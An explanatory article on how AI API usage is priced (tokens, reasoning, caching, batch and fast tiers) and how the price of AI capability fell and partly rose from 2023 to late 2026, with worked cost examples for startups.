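# Will AI prices keep falling, and what would a reversal mean for startups built on AI APIs?

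## How model use is priced and billed

A large language model is a program that reads text and generates more text. Most companies that build products on one don't run it themselves. Their software sends each request to a supplier through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program call another's. The supplier runs the model, returns the result and charges for the amount of text that went in and came out. A startup that sells a contract-review assistant, for example, pays more with each document its customers upload, at rates the supplier can change. Those rates fell steeply for years, rose for many buyers in the first half of 2026 and dropped by about 50% in the second half. Whether they will keep falling depends on which of several prices one means.

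### Sellers and buyers

The companies that train the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access both directly and through the large cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as outlets for that model. The platform sometimes only collects payment at Anthropic's rates and sometimes sets its own prices. Amazon bills for OpenAI models on its Bedrock service, and OpenAI warns that the prices there may differ from its own.

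Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so any host with suitable chips can run the models and compete on price. Gateways give a software developer one connection to many models from all these sellers. The data scientist Woolf (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that with a gateway such as OpenRouter, trying another model only requires changing a line of text in the request. Some intermediaries add a margin. Pika's *Claude Opus 5* lists that Anthropic model at $5.25 per million input tokens and $26.25 per million output tokens, 5% above Anthropic's own rates.

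Buyers range from single programmers to large corporations, and they switch suppliers. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-spending company Ramp, told Axios that a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending from one supplier to another within a month (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*).

### What the meter counts

Suppliers measure text in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and quote prices per million tokens. The investment firm BOND repeats OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a 300-word email is roughly 400 tokens. The count also depends on the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* states that Claude 4.7 and later models produce about 30% more tokens from the same text than earlier ones. A customer who switches from an earlier model to one of these at the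 same price per token therefore pays about 30% more for the same document.

Input is everything sent in a request, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output is what the model generates. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that output costs several times as much per token because the model has to produce it one token at a time. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, its model for long-running coding and office work.

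Many current models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and suppliers bill these reasoning tokens as output. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on one competition mathematics question. Both answered correctly, with visible answers of 562 and 586 tokens, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. As a result, the question cost about 2.5 times as much on Gemini, even though its rates are far lower. Across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens accounted for a median 94.7% of what the buyer spent on output.

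Most suppliers let the buyer turn this reasoning up or down with an effort setting. On OpenAI's metered business plans for ChatGPT, the rate per token is the same at every level, so the setting changes the bill only through the number of tokens. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) warns that a request that leaves the setting out still gets a default level of effort, which differs from model to model.

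The remaining terms on the bill, cache writes and cache reads, exist because a model keeps no memory between calls. The calling software has to resend the whole history each time, which matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, searching files or running code between steps. Suppliers store the processed form of this text for a while so that customers don't pay the full rate for it again. Storing it is a cache write, and reusing it is a cache read, which costs a small fraction of the input rate because the supplier skips most of the work.

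Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to store text in its cache for five minutes and twice the input rate to store it for an hour. Reading the cached text costs a tenth of the input rate on most of its models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5. At the tenth-rate read price, sending the same text twice costs 1.35 times the input rate with the five-minute cache, compared with twice the input rate without a cache. The hour-long cache saves money only from the third use, when the total is 2.2 times the input rate instead of three times. OpenAI's cache lasts longer, at 30 minutes for 1.25 times the input rate and 12 hours for 2.5 times, according to *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)*, a guide published at the end of October by the software vendor Morph.

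### Tiers, surcharges and subscriptions

Rates also depend on how soon the customer wants the answer. Anthropic takes 50% off work that customers submit as a batch and collect later, and doubles its rates for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. OpenAI's *Pricing* also lists a half-price batch tier and a fast mode, which the company called priority processing until July 2026. For input to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI charges $5 per million tokens in a batch, $10 at the standard rate and $20 in fast mode. The input rate doubles again for very long prompts. Both companies add 10% to keep processing in a particular region, and charge $10 per thousand web searches. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with large customers case by case, so they often pay less than the published rate.

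A flat subscription charges a fixed monthly fee instead of billing by the token. Bai and colleagues argue that this suits chat, because a typical user consumes a modest and predictable number of tokens. It suits agents badly because their token use is hard to predict. When the researchers ran eight models four times each on a set of software repair tasks, the most expensive run of a task cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the most extreme case two runs differed 30-fold in tokens. Suppliers have begun to combine subscriptions with billing by the token. Anthropic includes a monthly allowance of API credits in some subscriptions, and OpenAI's metered plans for business users of ChatGPT charge by the token for input, cached input and output. Startups are often in an awkward position because they pay their supplier by the token but charge their own customers by the month.

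### One agent's bill

Suppose an agent makes 60 calls to finish a job, starting with 20,000 tokens of context made up of instructions and some files. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context, of which the model generates 500 and the agent's tools return 1,500.

The first of the 60 calls sends 20,000 fresh tokens. Each of the other 59 sends 2,000 fresh tokens and reads everything older from the cache. These cache reads grow from 20,000 tokens on the second call to 22,000 on the third and 136,000 on the last. They average 78,000 tokens and total 4,602,000. Fresh input totals 138,000 tokens, and output totals 30,000. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, costs $5 per million tokens of input, $25 of output and $0.50 of cache reads. Its successor, Opus 5.5, released in September, costs $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cache reads.

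| | Tokens | Cost on Opus 5 | Cost on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 4,602,000 | $2.30 | $0.92 |
| Fresh input | 138,000 | $0.69 | $0.55 |
| Output | 30,000 | $0.75 | $0.60 |
| Total | 4,770,000 | $3.74 | $2.07 |

The job costs 45% less on the newer model, before the surcharge for cache writes. If the agent writes all 138,000 tokens of its fresh input to the five-minute cache, the surcharge is a quarter of the input rate, or about $0.17 on Opus 5 and $0.14 on Opus 5.5. The totals are then $3.91 and $2.21, a saving of 44%. With the hour-long cache, they are $4.43 and $2.62, a saving of 41%.

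Anthropic estimates that typical work billed by the token costs 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on the older model, partly because Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task. Input and output prices fell 20% and cache-read prices fell 60%, so the price cuts alone save 20% for a customer who never uses the cache and at most 60% for any customer.

Caching affects the bill more than the choice between these two models. Without it, the provider would charge the full input rate on 4.74 million tokens, and the Opus 5 bill would be $24.45. If a person leaves the agent waiting for six minutes before the last call, the five-minute cache expires, and re-reading the history costs about $0.68 before any write surcharge, instead of $0.07 for a cache read.

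Cache reads make up 96% of this agent's tokens, but only 61.5% of its cost on Opus 5 and 44% on Opus 5.5. Woolf writes that in agentic coding cache reads are "the vast majority (96% - 99%)" of spending on tokens. He infers that a 75% cut in the cache-read rate, which Anthropic made between its larger models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, lowers the cost of use by 70% to 75%. His range fits the share of tokens but is too high for the share of cost. The 60-call job costs $7.48 at Fable 5's rates and $4.03 at Fable 5.1's, a fall of 46%. Cache reads make up more of the cost in longer sessions, since each call re-reads a longer history. But even if an agent of this kind ran for 490 calls on Opus 5, nearly filling the model's million-token limit, they would make up only 92% of its cost.

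The share of cost from each type of token varies between real agents, as the arithmetic suggests. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran an open-weight model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five software tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Fresh input made up 13.4% of the cost, leaving about 35% for cache reads, although the cache served 96.3% of the input. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest item in both tokens and dollars for an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smékal cautions that these shares depend on the price schedule and the cache hit rate, and do not carry over to other models. A startup has to calculate the shares from its own usage records to tell which price change would hurt it.

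### Four meanings of "price"

The simplest meaning of "price" is the list price, the published rate per million tokens, with separate rates for input, output and cache reads. Reporters quote it and buyers use it to compare suppliers. Chen and colleagues report that practitioners commonly just add the input and output rates together. This leaves out cache reads, which were the biggest item on the bill for the agent above.

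Effective price is total spending divided by total tokens, across every model and token type a buyer used. The 60-call agent on Opus 5 paid $0.78 per million tokens, a rate that isn't on Anthropic's price list. Ramp calculates an index of this kind from what businesses spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips reports that the index peaked at $1.22 per million tokens in late February 2026 and had fallen 48% by October. Over the same period, OpenAI released its most expensive flagship in years, GPT-6 Astra, with an input rate twice that of GPT-5.5. The effective price still fell because both companies cut the rates on other models and because agents, which send mostly cached tokens, made up more of the traffic. An index from the data company Silicon Data, which covers more suppliers, fell 54% from its May peak, partly because customers also switched to cheap open-weight models.

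For a startup that sells finished work, the margin depends on the cost per task, which includes reasoning, retries and failures. To account for failures, the cloud consultancy DoiT divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a solved task. An attempt that costs $1 and succeeds half the time comes to $2 per solved task, while one that costs $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time comes to $1.67. The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and that someone notices every failure, so it understates the cost of models whose mistakes are hard to spot.

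A model with a lower list price can cost more per task. In the May 2026 revision of their study, Chen and colleagues compared eight models on twelve kinds of task, and in 32% of the pairings the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more over the whole set of tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a pricing reversal, meaning that two models rank one way by list price and the other way by actual cost at the same point in time. In a price reversal over time, by contrast, a buyer starts to pay more for the same work after years of paying less. This can also happen without any change in list prices. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* shows cost per benchmark task and price per token in separate charts.

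The effective price can also fall while the cost per task rises. Suppose a software change makes the 60-call agent need 120 calls for the same job. A larger share of its tokens are now cheap cache reads, so the effective price on Opus 5 drops from $0.78 to $0.66 per million. A finance team that tracked only the effective price would record an improvement, even though the job now costs $11.00, nearly three times as much as before.

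The last meaning, price at fixed ability, is the lowest cost at a given date of reaching a set score on a benchmark, a standard test for models, using any company's model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks. In 2026, however, the list price of OpenAI's flagship rose from $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 to $5 for GPT-5.5 and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. A startup whose task stays the same can benefit from the 13-fold fall if it keeps switching to newer models that do the task for less, but one whose customers expect the newest flagship has seen its price per input token quadruple.

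## Measuring how fast the price of a given ability falls

The figure of a 13-fold yearly fall comes from a procedure that anyone with test scores and old price lists can repeat. The researcher chooses a benchmark and a fixed score, such as 70% on a science exam, then finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date. Many models offer several effort settings with different costs and scores, so the search covers settings as well as models. The cost is the amount paid to answer a question, including reasoning tokens.

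Suppose the cheapest way to reach 70% costs $1.00 per question in January and $0.60 in April. It still costs $0.60 in July because nothing cheaper has arrived, then $0.15 in October and $0.08 the following January. To get a single rate, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of each cost and fits a straight line. A steady percentage fall forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because halving the cost covers the same distance whether it goes from $1.00 to $0.50 or from $0.10 to $0.05. Here the fitted line falls by 0.64 a quarter. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of −0.64 gives 0.53, so each quarter's cost is 53% of the previous quarter's, a fall of 47%.

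If 0.53 of the cost remains after each quarter, 0.53 to the fourth power, or 0.079, remains after a year. That is a fall of about 13-fold (1/0.079 = 12.7), or 92%. After one year, the resulting bills are closer together than these factors suggest. A $100 bill drops to $20 at a 5-fold yearly fall, $10 at 10-fold and about $8 at 13-fold.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The 47% figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) applied this method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3, which the paper dates to January 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months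 later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

The price in that example fell much faster than average. It dropped 725-fold in 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, whereas the average rate of 13-fold a year would have produced a drop of about 47-fold over the same period. Part of the reason for the faster fall is that prices drop fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at first, but only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

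The rate also depends on the subject. Costs fell 50–52% a quarter on mathematics problems (16- to 19-fold a year) and 39–43% a quarter on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year). The falls were not always smooth. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Epoch's results for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show costs staying nearly flat between 2025 and 2026, then dropping sharply in mid-2026. Roodman and Bye believe their figures are reasonably representative but caution that they are not exact. Based on coarser evidence, they think the same pace goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

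They also describe AI's price as falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century to 1973. These multiples compare slopes on a logarithmic scale. Battery costs, for example, fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or 13% a year, and the logarithm of AI's price falls 18 times as steeply.

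| Technology | Approximate fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 47% |
| Computing | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 13% |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 5% |

The detailed AI data cover about three years and the battery data 33, and TechSpot points out that the computing series stops in 2001. A short series from a technology's early years could easily overstate how fast its price falls over the long run. Even so, the slower rate that Epoch finds for two-year-old scores, a 4.7-fold or 79% fall each year, exceeds every other rate in the table.

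### Algorithms, chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to explain why prices fall. They collected the lowest token prices available between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, which tracks AI models and their prices. They multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair bugs in real software. They fitted the logarithm of cost as a function of both time and score, so the time trend shows how cost changed for models of equal performance.

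The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious buyer would skip it. In the table, a factor of 5 means the cost fell 5-fold in a year, and a factor below 1 means it rose. Brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
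| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | no estimate | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price a year. The software benchmark adds little support, because its estimate is based on 13 data points and its interval includes no price decline.

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the researchers used only the open-weight models, because competition among hosts should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of the chips. They then removed the effect of better chips, which they assumed cut costs by 30% a year. On both GPQA Diamond and AIME, that leaves prices falling a little over 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and more efficient model designs. A newer chip estimate barely changes the result. Epoch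 AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, and dividing by 1.49 still leaves a fall of about 3.1-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between open and closed models to competition reducing the closed suppliers' margins. The gap is small on GPQA Diamond and large on AIME, but the AIME confidence intervals overlap, so the data don't establish how much of the fall in prices came from pricing decisions.

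### Why the estimates disagree

Earlier estimates were often much higher. In March 2025, Epoch AI looked at six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls had all occurred in the previous year and might not last.

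Data from 2025 on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, suggested that the cost of a given score was halving about every two months, a 64-fold drop per year. Reaching the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 with GPT-4 itself and about $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model Meta released in December 2024. The cost therefore halved nearly nine times in 18 months.

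Benjamin Dichter wrote in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before. Zhu (2026) estimated a much slower fall in *The Price of Intelligence*, which compared posted token prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. For models of equal capability, the price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

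| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | About three years to early 2025 | Tokens, at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| WeirdML data | Mid-2023 to 2025 | Coding tasks, at a fixed score | About 64-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Tasks, at a fixed level of ability | About 30-fold |
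| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Answers, at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens, averaged over models of equal capability | 1.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues think their estimated rates of decline are lower than those in Epoch's 2025 study partly because they priced whole benchmark runs rather than individual tokens. Reasoning models use many more tokens than older ones, so the price of a token can fall much faster than the price of an answer. Their data also cover almost ten times as many models per benchmark and begin in April 2024, so they miss the first year after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

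Zhu's figure differs from Epoch's for other reasons. One is that Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest way to reach a given score. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two fixed levels of capability, and its token price fell only 37% a year at the lower level and 57% at the higher one. Changes in the number of tokens used are a likely reason for the rest. If a new model answers with half the tokens at the same price per token, Epoch's measure halves and Zhu's doesn't change. Zhu had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, so could not test this.

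By Zhu's results, a startup that stayed on one model throughout would have missed nearly all of the decline, because models that stayed on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. All of the 40% came from new models that were more capable than the old ones and sold at similar prices. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, around the arrival of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and there was no measurable decline from January to July 2026.

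### Does a benchmark score stand for the same ability?

All of these estimates assume that two models with the same score can do the same work. That may not hold, because benchmark questions leak into training data. A model trained on the answers scores above its real ability, and if newer cheap models were trained on more of them, the measured price falls faster than the true one. Zhu checked the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six of the nine that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions would cause this, but other differences between the years could too.

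Dropping those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated fall in price. In Zhu's main specification, the fall went from 40% a year to 29%, a difference within the margin of error. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, it went from 59% to 32%. The central estimate is still a fall in every version, and leaked exam answers could hardly explain why chess puzzles also became cheaper to solve. Contamination probably makes the decline look faster than it is, but doesn't explain why prices fell.

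The choice of score has a larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond results and found a 31-fold yearly fall in the highest group and a 1.7-fold fall in the lowest. Because choosing a single threshold can produce almost any result, Emberson and Roodman average over many. That average is of limited use to a particular startup. A company that sorts customer emails, which a cheap model could already do in 2024, should expect a yearly fall closer to the bottom of the range than to 13-fold. A company whose product only became possible with this year's models has more to gain from waiting.

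Paid work also differs from tests because it often involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result. For that reason, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article predicted, without offering data, that the price of finished work falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on an exam may still need more checking in paid work.

The price evidence is also weakest for the tests that most resemble work. The interval on SWE-bench Verified is wide, and Zhu estimated the trend in price per completed task in several ways, none of which could distinguish a fall from a rise. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so these estimates are weak evidence in either direction.

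Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A startup can avoid much of this problem by running the same procedure on its own work. It would take a sample of real jobs, set a pass mark, and record the cheapest model that passes whenever new models come out. The cost should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking. Suppose a company pays $1.00 per document in model fees and $1.00 for a person to review the result. If the fee falls 13-fold to $0.08, the total falls from $2.00 to $1.08, or 46%. If the cheaper model also makes more mistakes and review takes twice as long, the total is $2.08, slightly more than before.

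Where prices fell faster for closed models than for open-weight ones, some of the difference may reflect suppliers accepting lower margins, which they could later raise. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that is already public, and any host can undercut another that charges too much for it, so the open-weight rate of about 4.6-fold a year is safer to rely on. However, that rate applies only to the best-value open models. Across all open-weight models, the cost at a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes a rise.

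In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) uses Epoch's figures to argue that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' data suggest otherwise for cheap and mid-priced work, where open-weight models offered most of the best deals in November 2025. Closed models led mainly at the highest scores.

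### Buyers who always need the best model

A fixed score is the wrong measure for a buyer who switches to the best model at every release, because the score that buyer needs keeps rising. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though token prices generally fell. The size of the rise is uncertain because they had only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Across all the models they studied, whatever their scores, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

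Both trends can hold at once because reasoning models usually do better when they generate more text, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of running a model falls 10-fold but the next improvement in the score needs 100 times as much computation, the best result costs 10 times as much as before. As an extreme case, they cite OpenAI's run of o3 at high effort on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, which cost about $3,000 per task.

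How much a buyer loses by refusing to pay more depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, holding cost constant made much less difference. In mathematics, a model costing $0.10 to run could match what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. A startup that can stay a few months behind may get most of the benefit of falling prices. If its customers insist on the newest model the day it comes out, it can't use the fixed-score trend to predict its next bill, because the method gives no price for a score that no model has yet reached.

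## What buyers were charged from 2023 to the end of 2026

The average price US businesses paid per token had fallen to 46% of its January 2025 level by mid-November 2026, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz's (2026) analysis of Ramp data in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* After the spring increases, suppliers made their sharpest cuts between late July and the end of September 2026, and some of the discounts had begun to expire by December.

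### The fall to 2025

OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GPT-4 Turbo, released in late 2023, cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The models also got better over that period and accepted longer prompts.

Anthropic's prices changed later, and they went both up and down. In October 2025 it still charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, the same as for Opus 3. Every Sonnet model from 3.5 to 4.5 cost $3 and $15. Haiku, its smallest model, got more expensive with each version, from $0.25 and $1.25 for Haiku 3 to $0.80 and $4 for Haiku 3.5, then $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. A startup that upgraded through all three ended up paying four times as much per token. Anthropic made its big cut in November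 2025, when it launched Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, a third of the old Opus price.

### More expensive new models in early 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4 and charged about twice as much for it, at $5 for input and $30 for output. The online notes *AI API prices are rising* quote the programmer Simon Willison's view that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all "probing the price tolerance of their API customers."

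Google raised prices most on Flash, its line of faster and cheaper models. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 for input and $9 for output, three times the rates for Gemini 3 Flash. Its input rate is five times that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its output rate is 3.6 times as high. The 60-call agent job costs $1.17 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and $0.39 on Gemini 3 Flash, assuming it uses the same number of tokens on both. Google's top model was still the cheapest of the three companies' when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were current. Tunguz listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $12 for output, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 and $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7.

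Anthropic kept the Opus price at $5 and $25 through Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and in June it added a more expensive line, Fable, at $10 and $50. *AI API prices are rising* describes the increases as a pattern across all three companies, which overstates what Anthropic did.

In China, Zhipu raised the API prices of its GLM models by 83% in the first months of 2026. In April it announced a further 8% increase for its latest models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*. A model subject to both increases nearly doubled in price (1.83 × 1.08 = 1.98). By contrast, Alibaba offered its Qwen-3.6 model free through OpenRouter, where users consumed nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in a day. In April DeepSeek released V4 Flash, an open-weight model, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. A buyer willing to use these models could have avoided the spring increases.

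### The cuts from July to September

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol, the largest, kept GPT-5.5's price, and Luna cost a fifth as much. On July 30 OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. Sol's price stayed the same until August 21, when OpenAI announced a cut of about 20% for three months. Sol's output rate fell by more than that, from $30 to $20, or a third.

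Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 on June 30 at $2 and $10, a third below earlier Sonnet models. It first described the price as a launch offer, then made it permanent on August 10. On September 22 OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol 50% below its predecessor's promotional price, while Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. Both companies attributed the lower prices to more efficient serving. A week later OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the cache-read rate.

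The table gives list prices per million tokens. The last column shows what the 60-call agent job would cost at each set of rates, excluding any surcharge for cache writes. The calculation uses the same token counts for every model, although actual counts differ.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | 60-call job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | – | – |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 | $1.50 | $11.22 |
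| By April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $3.89 |
| First half of 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9 | $0.15 | $1.17 |
| June 26, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 | $3.89 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.10 | $0.78 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $3.74 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.16 |
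| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | $2.99 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $4.03 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1 | $7.48 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.07 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $2.07 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1.04 |
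| To November 30 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, promotion | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1.04 |
| From December 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $2.07 |

The price lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud confirm the rates for Gemini 4 and the models released in September, except GPT-6.1 Sol, whose rates come from Woolf. Most of the summer prices and dates also come from his timeline. The table omits OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all released in November, so buyers comparing current models need to look up those rates too.

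Between June 26 and September 29, the job's cost on OpenAI's Sol models fell 73%, from $3.89 to $1.04, close to Woolf's estimate that the line became 75% cheaper. On the Luna models it fell 90%, from $0.78 to about $0.07. The same job costs even less, about $0.04, on the DeepSeek model from April, where cache reads cost $0.0028 per million tokens.

Prices for the top models hardly fell. GPT-6 Astra costs the same for input as GPT-4 Turbo did almost three years earlier, and two-thirds more for output. But the premium was worth paying only briefly. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after Astra at about a seventh of the cost per job, and Woolf found the two comparable in his own use. That is one programmer's impression, but it illustrates how a startup can overpay by staying for a few months on the model it chose at launch.

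### What businesses actually paid

Few buyers pay the list price on all their tokens, so several companies publish indices of effective prices. The indices all show that prices roughly halved, though they cover different buyers.

| Index | What it covers | Starting point | October 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Payments by businesses to OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22, late February 2026 (peak) | About $0.63 | 48% |
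| Silicon Data | Many suppliers, weighted by volume | $2.07, late May 2026 (peak) | Under $1 | 54% |
| Vercel | Requests through its gateway | April 2026 level | 43.3% of that level | 57% |

Ramp connects to its customers' accounts with AI suppliers and records what they paid and how many tokens they used, so its rates include the savings from caching. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* reports that in April 2026 businesses paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose list price for input alone is $3. They paid $1.42 for GPT-5.5 and $2.31 for the much older GPT-4o. Ramp attributes the Sonnet gap to caching. Workflows that reuse the same instructions and documents find over 80% of their input in the cache, while those that process new material each time find less than 20%. Ramp estimates that this creates a fivefold difference in cost for the same model.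 A startup that mostly processes new material can therefore pay far more than the average because of its workload rather than poor negotiation.

The Ramp index also mostly reflects what a few heavy users pay. Kharazian (2026) writes in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers, and that these are largely technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. Tunguz points out that corporate-card data also miss contracts signed directly with a supplier and purchases through cloud marketplaces. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those channels. Large customers often negotiate discounts there, so the true average is probably lower than Ramp's.

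Kharazian reported on November 11 that the average price had fallen another 21% in a month. The mid-November price was about $0.50 if the whole drop came after the October reading of about $0.63, and between those figures if some of it came before.

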